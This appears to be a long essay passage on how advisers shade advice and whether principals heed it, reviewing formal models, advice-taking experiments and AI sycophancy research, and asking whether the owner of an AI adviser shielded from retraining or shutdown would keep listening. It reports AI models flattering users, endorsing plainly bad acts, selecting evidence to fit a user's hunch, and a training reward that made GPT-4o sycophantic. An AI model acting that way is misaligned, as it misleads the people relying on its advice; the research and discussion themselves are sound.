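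Morris identifies when the result fails. The honest adviser can still tell the truth if the present decision matters more than the later ones, if he can prove afterwards what his evidence showed, or if the principal can commit herself in advance to rewarding accuracy. The result also depends on the principal suspecting bias in one direction. If she thinks the adviser is equally likely to be a hawk or a dove, and he can only say yes or no, neither answer makes him look worse. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is also more likely to stay honest.

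Intelligence analysts meet few of these conditions. Their evidence often depends on judgement they can't prove to an outsider, and presidents tend to suspect their agencies of leaning one way. Nixon, for example, thought the CIA was full of liberals, so on Morris's reasoning its analysts stood to gain by sounding hawkish even if he could not dismiss them.

An adviser would have no reason to protect his reputation if the principal never learned about his past reports, as might happen if a different official took over for each decision. But reputation also makes biased advisers behave better for fear of exposure and helps the principal identify them. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

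An adviser may also shade his advice because he fears that the principal will reject everything he proposes. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik 2013), the adviser and the principal agree about which of several projects is best, but only she cares about the value of doing none of them. When doing nothing is moderately attractive to her, he recommends a project that looks good at first sight, even if both would be better off with another that is harder to justify to her. The risk of being ignored is therefore enough to make him less candid, even if he faces no punishment.

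### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

If flat pay weakens an adviser's motive to work, a difference of opinion with the principal might restore it. Che and Kartik (2009) studied an adviser who wants the same results as the principal but starts with a different belief about how to get them. Finding evidence takes effort, and the adviser can hide what he finds but not falsify it. According to Migrow and colleagues' summary, such an adviser may work harder to find and disclose evidence than one who already agrees with the principal.

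An adviser who disagrees with the principal expects the evidence to prove him right, and so to change her mind. Suppose that stopping a bad plan is worth 10 to each of them, and that investigating lowers the adviser's payoff by 4 but is certain to reveal whether the plan is bad. The principal thinks the plan has a 70% chance of being good, and will go ahead unless he shows her that it is bad. An adviser who shares her belief expects a 30% chance of stopping a bad plan, which is worth 3 to him, so he does not investigate. An adviser who thinks the plan has only a 40% chance of being good expects a 60% chance of stopping a bad plan, which is worth 6 to him, so he investigates.

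The drawback is that an adviser who disagrees with the principal may keep quiet about evidence that supports her original opinion. If she knows this, she will suspect him of hiding something whenever he reports nothing, which gives him another reason to find evidence he can show her. Che and Kartik find that she may still do better with him than with an adviser who agrees with her.

This is compatible with Crawford and Sobel because the two models involve different kinds of disagreement. Crawford and Sobel's adviser wants a different outcome from the principal, so no evidence would end the disagreement, and he can say anything he likes. Che and Kartik's adviser would change his mind if the facts went against him. An intelligence agency could use this by assigning a sceptic to a question on which everyone agrees, provided that he has to produce evidence that others can examine. Without that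 requirement, the principal would have to take his word, and she would have less reason to believe him than to believe a colleague who shared her view.

### Principals who want comfort or cover

Most of these conclusions fail if the principal does not want to be right. A principal who wants comfort would also choose Calvert's friendly adviser, but she would value his 87 approvals rather than his 13 objections, and she would prefer an adviser who never objected. Her choice of adviser would not reveal her motive. Her response to a rare objection would be better evidence, because Calvert's principal drops the plan, while one who wants comfort is more likely to dismiss the adviser.

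The other models change in similar ways if the principal enjoys agreement. She has no reason to give up the incentives that produce Prendergast's yes-men, and she would not hire Che and Kartik's sceptic. In Crawford and Sobel's model, shared goals no longer help, because an adviser who wants what she wants will reassure her. Protecting him would make his reports more honest and therefore less welcome, so the fear that protection makes principals less likely to listen to advisers is most reasonable when the principal enjoys agreement.

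It is not clear how many principals are like this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants did not prefer a more sycophantic AI adviser. A principal can also get comforting advice without asking for it. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) proves that a sufficiently biased policymaker will receive information that shares her bias. She may then sincerely believe that independent sources support her.

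Being rational does little to protect a principal who does not know that her adviser is trying to please her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who asks an AI system for evidence about a hunch and receives examples chosen to fit it. Suppose a manager thinks customers like a new product, and her assistant picks out ten happy reviews to show her. If she takes them for a fair sample, it is rational for her to become more confident, but she is no closer to the truth. Crawford and Sobel's principal avoids this mistake because she knows what her adviser wants.

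A principal who needs public justification, as leaders do in Rovner's oversell model, may choose an adviser partly to persuade others. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work by adding a parliament that must approve a minister's plan. The minister learns most from an adviser who shares her leanings exactly. But if parliament is much more sceptical than she is, that adviser's approval will not win its vote, and she does better with someone whose views are closer to those of the median member, who casts the deciding vote.

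A simplified example shows what she loses as a result. Suppose that a project's basic value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and that the minister values each project at 0.4 above its basic value and the median member at 0.4 below. An adviser who agrees with the minister recommends every project with a basic value above −0.4. Those projects average 0.3, less than the 0.4 the median member needs to approve them. An adviser who values projects at only 0.2 above their basic value recommends those above −0.2, which average 0.4, just enough. To get any projects through, the minister gives up the ones between −0.4 and −0.2, which she would have liked.

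In Letterie and Swank's model, the minister chooses her adviser but cannot change what he reports. The leaders in the oversell cases could change what their advisers reported, and did so when the findings did not help them. A rational parliament that knew this would give the advisers' endorsement little weight. A principal who wants political cover therefore has a reason to protect her advisers before they report, because the public will believe them more, though she will have reason to regret it if their findings go against her.

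## Experiments: whose advice people take

In formal models, principals listen whenever a report is informative. Psychologists have tested whether real people do the same, mostly with a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates something, such as the value of the coins in a jar, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The researchers decide which advice each participant sees, so participants can't avoid advisers they distrust.

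The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, which is the participant's revision divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30 out of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if he adopts it. If the adviser agrees with the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so these experiments can't measure how much an adviser influences a decision by confirming what the principal already thinks.

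*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that the average weight in such studies is typically about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. Only signs of quality predicted the weight independently of the studies' other features.

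Most people would do better to move further toward the advice. If the truth in the example is 160, the first guess is off by 60 and the advice by 40. Settling on 130 leaves an error of 30, but going halfway, to 150, would leave an error of only 10. When two people are equally well informed, splitting the difference usually works best, because their errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel out.

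An average weight of 0.3 can also come from very different behaviour. Earlier work by Soll and Larrick found that the weights people give advice cluster at 0, around 0.5 and at 1. If half of a group ignored the advice, 40% split the difference and 10% adopted it, the average would be 0.3 although nobody had moved 30% of the way towards the advice. The average therefore doesn't show whether a principal partly discounts every warning or ignores half of them.

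### Why people discount advice

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations for this discounting. People may anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, or they may trust their own view more because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If the second explanation is right, people should discount advice less when advisers explain themselves. In most experiments the advice is only a number, whereas an intelligence estimate contains pages of reasoning, so these experiments may overstate how much readers discount an analyst's work.

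Vanity about one's own ability seems a less likely explanation. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants learned the right answer after every trial, and in one experiment they were also told how they compared with the adviser. Participants gave better advisers more weight, but still favoured their own judgement when nothing justified it. On average, they missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

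Bailey and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what an adviser gains by softening a report. Suppose that a principal expects 100 enemy tanks and the adviser's evidence points to 200. If the principal treats a blunt report of 200 as low-quality advice, he moves his estimate 32% of the way, to 132. If the adviser says 150 and the principal treats that as high-quality advice, he moves 48% of the smaller gap, to 124. A softened figure would have to be above about 167 to move him further than the blunt one. A report of 150 would do so only if he gave the blunt report a weight below 0.24, which is possible if he distrusts any figure so far from his own. Even then, he would have a less accurate idea of what the adviser knows.

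### Power and confidence

Principals have power over other people, and several experiments suggest that feeling powerful makes people take less advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) begins with a study of 208 people who were about to start business school. They rated their own power at work, including their say over pay and hiring, and coworkers rated how open they were to other people's opinions. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as how good a leader coworkers thought the person was, people at the top of the six-point power scale were rated about a quarter of a point less open than people at the bottom. Without those adjustments, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

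The second study measured behaviour. Sixty-three students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities and then saw another student's answers, which were correct to the nearest hundred dollars. Students who said they generally had more power over others gave those answers less weight.

Neither study could show that power was the cause, so the researchers tried to make people feel powerful. In the third study, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars and then spent two minutes writing. One group described a time when they had held power over others, another described a time when they had lacked it, and a control group listed recent meals. The first group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the second group and 0.26 for the control group. Feeling powerful therefore seems to have made people less open to advice, while feeling powerless made little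 difference. A fourth study, of 126 students, used real advice of varying quality and found weights of 0.19 and 0.25.

Confidence seems to explain much of the effect. In both experiments, participants who had written about having power were more confident in their first estimates, although those estimates were no more accurate. More confident participants changed their estimates less. In the fourth study, those who had written about having power also finished with larger errors, an average of $10,015 against $8,748. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding.

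Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, used a similar writing task and found much larger effects. In their second experiment, which also used jars of coins, participants who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.14, against 0.63 for those who had written about lacking it. In the third experiment, powerful participants also took no account of expertise. The researchers told some participants that their adviser had been among the top 5% of earlier estimators, and others that the adviser was average. Participants who felt powerless completely ignored the expert in 6.7% of their judgements and the average adviser in 31%, while those who felt powerful ignored each more than half the time.

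Tost and colleagues argue that this happens because an expert threatens a powerful person's standing. In the third experiment, powerful participants reported feeling more competitive than powerless ones when the adviser was an expert, but not when he was average. The more competitive they felt, the more confident they were and the less they adjusted their judgements. In the fourth experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power, then learned that they would later either cooperate with their adviser or compete against him. Those who expected to compete ignored the expert in 38.7% of their judgements, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate.

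If that result is sound, a protected adviser should try not to look like a rival. Nixon saw the CIA as a political opponent, so its expertise would, by the same reasoning, have made him more resistant to its advice. Tost and colleagues changed what participants expected to do with the adviser later. Protection need not create such a rivalry, because an adviser with secure tenure can still work on a shared task.

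There are serious reasons to doubt the result, however. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported that Harvard ended the employment of Francesca Gino, the second author, in May 2025. Washington Examiner's *Harvard revokes tenure from professor for first time in eight decades* reported that the university had found research misconduct in four of her papers. The paper on power and advice is not one of them, and Fox News' *Harvard revokes professor's tenure in rare move amid data manipulation allegations* notes that Gino maintains her innocence. But Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her colleagues where the data in their joint papers came from, lists the paper's four experiments as Gino's, though it has not vetted the answers it received.

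The effect is also suspiciously large. The gap between 0.14 and 0.63 is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a few sentences of writing. See and colleagues found a gap of only 0.09 on almost the same task. Their estimate is safer to rely on, and Gino was not a coauthor of their paper.

The writing task has problems that affect both papers. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, a study of 1,632 people, found that participants were more likely to guess what the researchers expected after this kind of task than after receiving real control over resources. Asking them how powerful they felt made correct guesses even more likely. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, such tasks failed to change people's sense of power in two of three studies whose plans the researchers had registered in advance. The case that power reduces advice-taking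 therefore rests on a modest laboratory effect and a weak correlation among coworkers. A president's power is real and lasts for years, so it could affect him much more, but these studies cannot show that.

### Paid advice and welcome news

Paying for advice may make people use it more. Tost and colleagues cite two papers, Gino (2008) and Patt, Bowles and Cash (2006), in which decision-makers gave more weight to advice that was costly to obtain. A likely reason is that people dislike feeling they have wasted money. Gino wrote the first paper alone, so Many Co-Authors had no co-author to ask about its data, and the finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. It also may not apply to salaried advisers, because a president doesn't pay for an estimate himself and the government pays the same whether or not he reads it.

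Another limit of judge-advisor experiments is that everyone in them sees the advice, whereas people outside the laboratory choose what to read. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies in which nearly 8,000 participants could choose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. It found a moderate preference for supporting information, of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). The preference was stronger when people held a view with conviction or when the view touched their values. It reversed when the challenging information would help them achieve a goal.

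The reversal supports Steinberg's claim that policymakers accept bad news if it is reliable and arrives in time to use. The effect of conviction fits the cases where leaders had staked their reputations on a policy, although those leaders also had political reasons to avoid contrary findings. Hart and colleagues found that people who were confident in their view were less inclined to avoid challenges to it, while See and colleagues found that confident people changed their views less after seeing advice. Both findings can be true of the same principal, who might gladly read a dissenting report because he is sure it won't change his mind.

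### Advice from machines

Early research on computer advice produced two findings that seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people usually gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals were an exception, relying on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did and making less accurate judgments as a result. The algorithms in these studies gave only estimates. Current systems also hold conversations, give reasons and can flatter, so the older results are a poor guide to how people treat current systems.

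Recent experiments find that people give AI advice about as much weight as human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts with help from an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert. The estimated weight on the advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI, so its higher weight may not reflect a real difference.

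When participants saw both AI recommendations together, they put a weight of 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. If they also put 0.35 on their own forecast when they saw the enterprise AI alone, then all of the personal AI's weight came from the enterprise AI's share. A principal who consults a rival adviser may therefore reduce the original adviser's influence without becoming more open to advice overall.

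People can also like an adviser without following the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of £97 to give to charity after talking to an AI system, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but the three groups' donations did not differ. The AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amount, about £37 and £36, which helps explain why they had similar effects. It doesn't explain why neither changed donations compared with no advice, unless people were already going to give roughly that much.

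When the researchers put the decision to the AI system directly, it gave the full £97 in all 20 trials, even when they told it to act as an adviser. In conversation it recommended something different, perhaps because it adjusted to what each person seemed willing to give. Adjusting is reasonable when the question is how generous to be, but on a factual question it would be soft politicization.

Experts can also find AI advice appealing. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had experts compare AI answers to everyday personal problems with the most popular answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI answers higher for effectiveness and warmth, and said they would be more willing to seek such advice again. OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy. The study recorded the experts' opinions of the advice but did not test whether following it helped.

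### Advisers that flatter

The best evidence that people reward flattering advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or breaking the law. The models also endorsed an average of 47% of the plainly bad acts on a list, such as forging a supervisor's signature, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

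Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person asking for advice, and saw a reply from either a sycophantic AI model or one told to be critical but polite. Others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After a single exchange, participants who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. One possible reason, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their side of the quarrel.

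Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it. PsyPost reports that they trusted both its competence and its morals, and often called it fair and honest. The effect was stronger among those who thought the chatbot was objective. A principal may therefore think an adviser is independent because it keeps agreeing with him.

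The Decoder reports that giving the replies a neutral, machine-like tone did not significantly change how participants judged their own fault or whether they wanted to make peace. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system did not protect them either. The harm seems to come from what the system endorses rather than from a friendly tone.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four AI models, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that argued back. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as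 unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased. They also enjoyed the disagreeable ones less and were less inclined to use them again, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. The work had not been peer-reviewed when PsyPost described it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

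Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. People enjoyed the chatbots because they felt validated, but the one-sided choice of facts made their opinions more extreme. This is encouraging for honest advisers, because a system could in principle acknowledge a user's concerns and still report the facts on both sides. Betts draws a similar distinction between how analysts present a conclusion and what they conclude. A chatbot that is pleasant about the person and blunt about the evidence would be worth testing, since neither study's alternative to flattery was quite like that.

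Neither study had a correct answer to check the advice against. In a quarrel, the flattering reply may sometimes be right, and a person who becomes more certain about a political issue isn't necessarily mistaken. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* avoids this problem with an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from an AI system. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the person's existing guess, and it harmed discovery about as much as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. People who received an unbiased sample of examples found the rule about five times as often.

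Other work suggests that sycophantic advice can still do some good. An experiment whose abstract Human Progress reposted tested 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of economic and social decision. The AI adviser flattered them and mostly offered points that supported their first leanings, yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. This is possibly because people already knew the arguments for their own side. Someone who has thought of three reasons for a plan and none against it learns nothing from hearing those reasons again, but may change their mind when the AI adds a single objection.

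It is also unclear how much people want flattery when making a decision. Participants in Cheng's and Rathje's studies preferred the more sycophantic adviser, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's did not. The type of question may explain the difference. People who describe a quarrel or defend a political opinion have their self-image at stake, while someone choosing between two investments mainly wants to pick the better one. If so, a principal is most likely to prefer flattery on the policies he identifies with.

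### Do people stay with a candid adviser that proves more accurate?

A direct test would let people choose repeatedly between a flattering AI adviser and a candid one, and show them how often each was right. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest study is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which participants had conversations with AI assistants of differing reliability. They adjusted their trust to the assistant's record when they learned the right answers, but otherwise failed to tell the assistants apart.

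A candid adviser may therefore keep its audience if the principal can check the results. However, participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw the results and still avoided the better forecaster. But they were choosing between an algorithm and human judgement. If both advisers were AIs, any general dislike of machines would not affect the choice, and accuracy could be the main difference people notice.

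In government, the results often come too late for anyone to learn from them. Spy planes exposed the mistaken estimate on Cuba within a month, but the type of Soviet missile disputed in 1969 did not appear until 1975, after both Nixon and Helms had left office. Many warnings are never clearly tested, because the principal acts on them and the predicted event does not happen. A company that uses an AI system to forecast next week's sales gets far better feedback than a president who asks about another country's intentions.

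### From coin jars to cabinets

Most participants in these experiments were students or adults working online, and they had little at stake. Tost and colleagues, for example, paid a dollar for each good estimate. Larger stakes could make a principal more careful, as Hart and colleagues' finding about useful information suggests, or more defensive if admitting a mistake would end his career. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study are a rare exception, and their greater resistance to algorithmic advice shows that results from students may not carry over to officials.

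Participants also usually met an adviser for only a few minutes, so they had no years of goodwill or resentment to draw on and no reason to fear that the advice would leak. Nor can the laboratory reproduce a principal who is too busy to open the report. Kent's first condition for a successful warning was that it be read, but the weight of advice measures only how people respond to advice they have already received.

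The most important gap is that hardly any of this research varies the adviser's independence. Researchers have compared experts with novices, machines with people, and flattering replies with critical ones. The last comparison doesn't test independence, because the critical adviser has orders to criticise and isn't free to report what he finds. Participants in the standard design cannot punish the adviser for an unwelcome estimate, so the design can't show whether people who had that power would listen more or less after losing it.

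An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Participants playing the principal would hold an opinion that they had some reason to defend, and advisers would see evidence about whether it was right. In half of the pairs, the principal could cut the adviser's pay after reading the report. In the other half, the pay would be fixed, and everyone would know it. Comparing the reports with the evidence would show how much more candid protection made the advisers, and comparing how much weight principals gave the reports would show whether protected advisers had less influence. Protected advisers would probably send more bad news, though, and principals might give their reports less weight for that reason rather than because of the protection. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need to give some principals identical reports from protected and unprotected advisers.

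## Would the owner of an independent AI adviser stop listening?

Many companies and governments already consult AI systems, and whoever runs such a system can often change its answers by editing a few lines of instructions. Suppose an owner gave up that power. His AI system reads his files, makes forecasts and assesses his plans, while an outside custodian controls its training and instructions. The owner cannot edit the system's findings, or retrain, replace or shut down the system for reporting them. He still makes every decision, and nobody can force him to open a report or believe it.

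The custodian would have to protect more than the wording of the reports, because an owner who can't edit an AI adviser's findings could still cut its computing time, withhold files or forbid it to discuss a subject. Lippmann wanted his research staff to have secure funds, tenure and access to the facts, and an AI adviser would need all of these in some form. No widely used system seems to have had such protection, so the available records show how owners treat advisers they are free to change and give only indirect evidence of how they would treat a protected one.

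The argument that this protection would backfire has four premises, drawn together from the human cases rather than taken from any one author.

1. The owner can consult something else.
2. The owner prefers welcome advice.
3. Protection makes the adviser's reports less welcome, or less useful, than those of unprotected rivals.
4. Nothing else gives the owner a reason to keep listening.

If all four are true, the owner turns to a rival, and the protected system writes honest reports that change nothing. Even then, protection does harm only if an unprotected adviser would have had more influence. A flattering system has little influence because it leaves out most bad news. In the invented example at the start, protection did net harm only if the principal went from heeding 90% of the protected adviser's reports to heeding fewer than 38%.

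### A second opinion is cheap

A president who wanted a different answer about Soviet missiles had to assemble a panel of experts and give them months to work, but the owner of an AI adviser can get one on his phone. In July 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Financial Express' *‘I was wrong about Anthropic’, Elon Musk hails Claude Fable*. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. At those prices, a 750-word second opinion on a 7,500-word report would cost about 2.6 cents.

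Rival systems also give different answers. In February 2026 Musk posted several chatbots' replies when asked whether the United States stands on stolen land. Grok rejected the idea, ChatGPT's short answer was yes, and Anthropic's Claude called it a contested question. Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land* reports that Musk praised Grok's reply and called the others "weak sauce". Someone who already had an answer in mind could have picked the chatbot that gave it. They might not even have needed to switch chatbots, because Grok reportedly gave a much less flattering account of American history when someone asked it separately.

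The rival may have less information, however. A protected adviser with access to a company's accounts can detect that a supplier is in trouble, while an outside chatbot has only what the owner gives it. Secrecy laws might stop an official from sharing much with it. But an owner who is free to share the protected adviser's report can paste it into the rival and ask for the report's weak points, and he will probably get a list whether or not the report is sound. The first premise still holds for almost any owner.

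### Owners who dislike the answers

In early 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about what the Pentagon could use Claude for, and it would have arisen even if the Pentagon had liked every answer Claude gave. It is therefore not evidence that a government will abandon an adviser for being candid.

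The changes to Grok are better evidence. When a user asked the chatbot what the greatest threat to Western civilization was, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his main worries, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In June 2025 he also objected when Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim several studies support. By 6 July the company had told Grok to be "politically incorrect". When The New York Times then asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok named the left.

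The newspaper tested the changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts, or standing instructions, that the company had written over time. By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Editing the prompt was quick and cheap but clumsy. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok, under its new instructions, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

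A more recent case is less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that helps people find federal services. On its first day, the chatbot told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, which Trump insists he won. Democrats shared its answers. The next day it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

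The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* asserts much more confidently that someone interfered. The magazine is hostile to Trump, but its before-and-after comparisons are informative. On the first day, the chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034 because of Trump's budget law. A day later, it declined to give such estimates. The magazine also reports that the chatbot stopped answering a question about Trump's claim to have inherited the worst inflation in history, but AFP found that it still contradicted him on inflation that day. The different wording of the two questions may explain the discrepancy.

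Some of this has an innocent explanation. The chatbot's main job was never political fact-checking, and it had refused some questions on its first day because the answers required information from outside the federal government, as Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims* notes. But a question about who will lose health coverage is close to the purpose of a guide to federal services. If officials did intervene, they made the chatbot decline questions rather than give false answers. An owner could do the same to an adviser whose findings he cannot edit, so the custodian would also have to control what the adviser may discuss.

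Trump's media company left a similar tool alone for months, even though it publicly contradicted him. In August 2025 the company's social network, Truth Social, introduced a search engine built by the AI company Perplexity. Within about a week, The Independent's *Trump’s new AI chatbot keeps fact-checking him* reported that it was contradicting the president on some of his core policies. David Karpf, who studies political communication, joked in Newstalk ZB's *Too woke for them* that the owners' AI was too "woke" for them. In November political analysts could still use the tool to fact-check Trump's claims, according to Raw Story's *'Remarkable': Analysts gobsmacked as Trump's own platform brutally fact-checks him*. The company may not have cared, or it may have found a supplier's product hard to change.

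All these systems talk to the public, so none is quite an adviser to its owner. Musk had a reason to change what Grok told millions of people even if he would have tolerated the same answer in private, just as Johnson's officials left Helms's secret memorandum alone. The records therefore support a narrower version of the second premise, that some owners dislike systems that contradict them in public. They don't show whether an owner would stop reading unwelcome reports that only he could see.

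### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

Subscribers to a chatbot don't own it, but in one respect they are more like the owner of a protected adviser than Musk is, because they can't retrain it. They can adjust its tone, but if they dislike what it tells them, they can only complain or leave.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. OpenAI trains the model by scoring many of its responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

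Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reaction and released it. OpenAI then found that the model was encouraging people's anger and impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

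A different dispute followed that August, when OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 without warning. Users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that the model returned for paying customers. Altman also promised to make GPT-5 warmer, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025).

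People had several complaints about GPT-5, so their reaction doesn't prove that they demand flattery, even though OpenAI said the model was less sycophantic. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some people had lost a way of working that depended on the old models, while others missed a personality they had grown attached to. One popular post credited GPT-4o with helping its author through depression. TechCentral.ie adds that users found GPT-5 slower and its answers shorter. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI brought back was also not the one it had withdrawn in April. These reports don't show how many people would have minded a model that was just as warm and quick but more candid.

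When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o that February, it said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a second revolt, partly over the newer model's colder manner. Based on ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users the previous August, 0.1% would be about 700,000 people, enough for a loud protest. The figure understates demand, since free users could not choose GPT-4o and many people never change a default setting. Still, nearly everyone kept using ChatGPT without it.

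OpenAI says feedback from the protest directly shaped the personality of its next two models. The custodian of a protected adviser would face similar complaints and could make the adviser warmer, as long as it did not change the findings. Consumers are also a poor guide to owners because they have less to lose from flattery. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day loses little by getting it, but a company that builds a factory on flattering forecasts loses the cost of the factory.

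### Would protection spoil the advice?

The third premise combines two complaints about protected advice. The advice might be less welcome because it contains more bad news, and less useful because the adviser doesn't adapt to what the owner needs.

An adviser that was leaving out bad news will almost certainly report more of it once it is independent. Whether its reports become less welcome overall depends on whether the owner wants to be right or wants comfort or a mouthpiece. In the formal models, a principal who wants to be right values an adviser more once she knows that he has no reason to please her, and Grok is a useful example of why. After Musk publicly promised to fix its answers, Grok's agreement with him on those subjects gave him almost no information, because he could not know whether it came from the evidence or from the new instructions. Its agreement became less informative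 with every change that made it more agreeable.

Business customers seem to get something closer to protected advice. The Decoder reports that Musk's company also offered businesses "Unprompted Grok", a version without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same political questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The company may have thought firms would not pay for slanted answers, or it may have left the instructions out so that firms could write their own. Either way, it saw no need to give business customers the slant it gave the public.

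The complaint about usefulness is stronger if protecting an adviser also distances it from the owner. An adviser that refuses to learn the owner's plans, deadlines and vocabulary will often answer the wrong question. GPT-5's reception shows how quickly people resent a system that no longer fits how they work. But that resentment came from a change in the service, and a custodian can protect the adviser's findings without changing the service.

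### What might keep the owner listening

The fourth premise, that nothing else keeps the owner listening, is the easiest to attack. There are at least five reasons an owner might keep using an adviser whose findings he dislikes, but each has a weakness.

**The adviser may do other valuable work.** Suppose a protected system's work is worth 10 to its owner, and its unwelcome findings bother him as much as a loss of 3. He would then switch to a rival that never bothers him only if its work were worth more than 7. Musk's changing opinion of Anthropic suggests that capability can outweigh dislike. In February 2026 he called its models biased and predicted that the company was doomed. In July he wrote that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic" and that no company had released a model as good. He also had money at stake. Financial Express reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion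 a month to lease a data centre. He could also admire a model without taking its advice.

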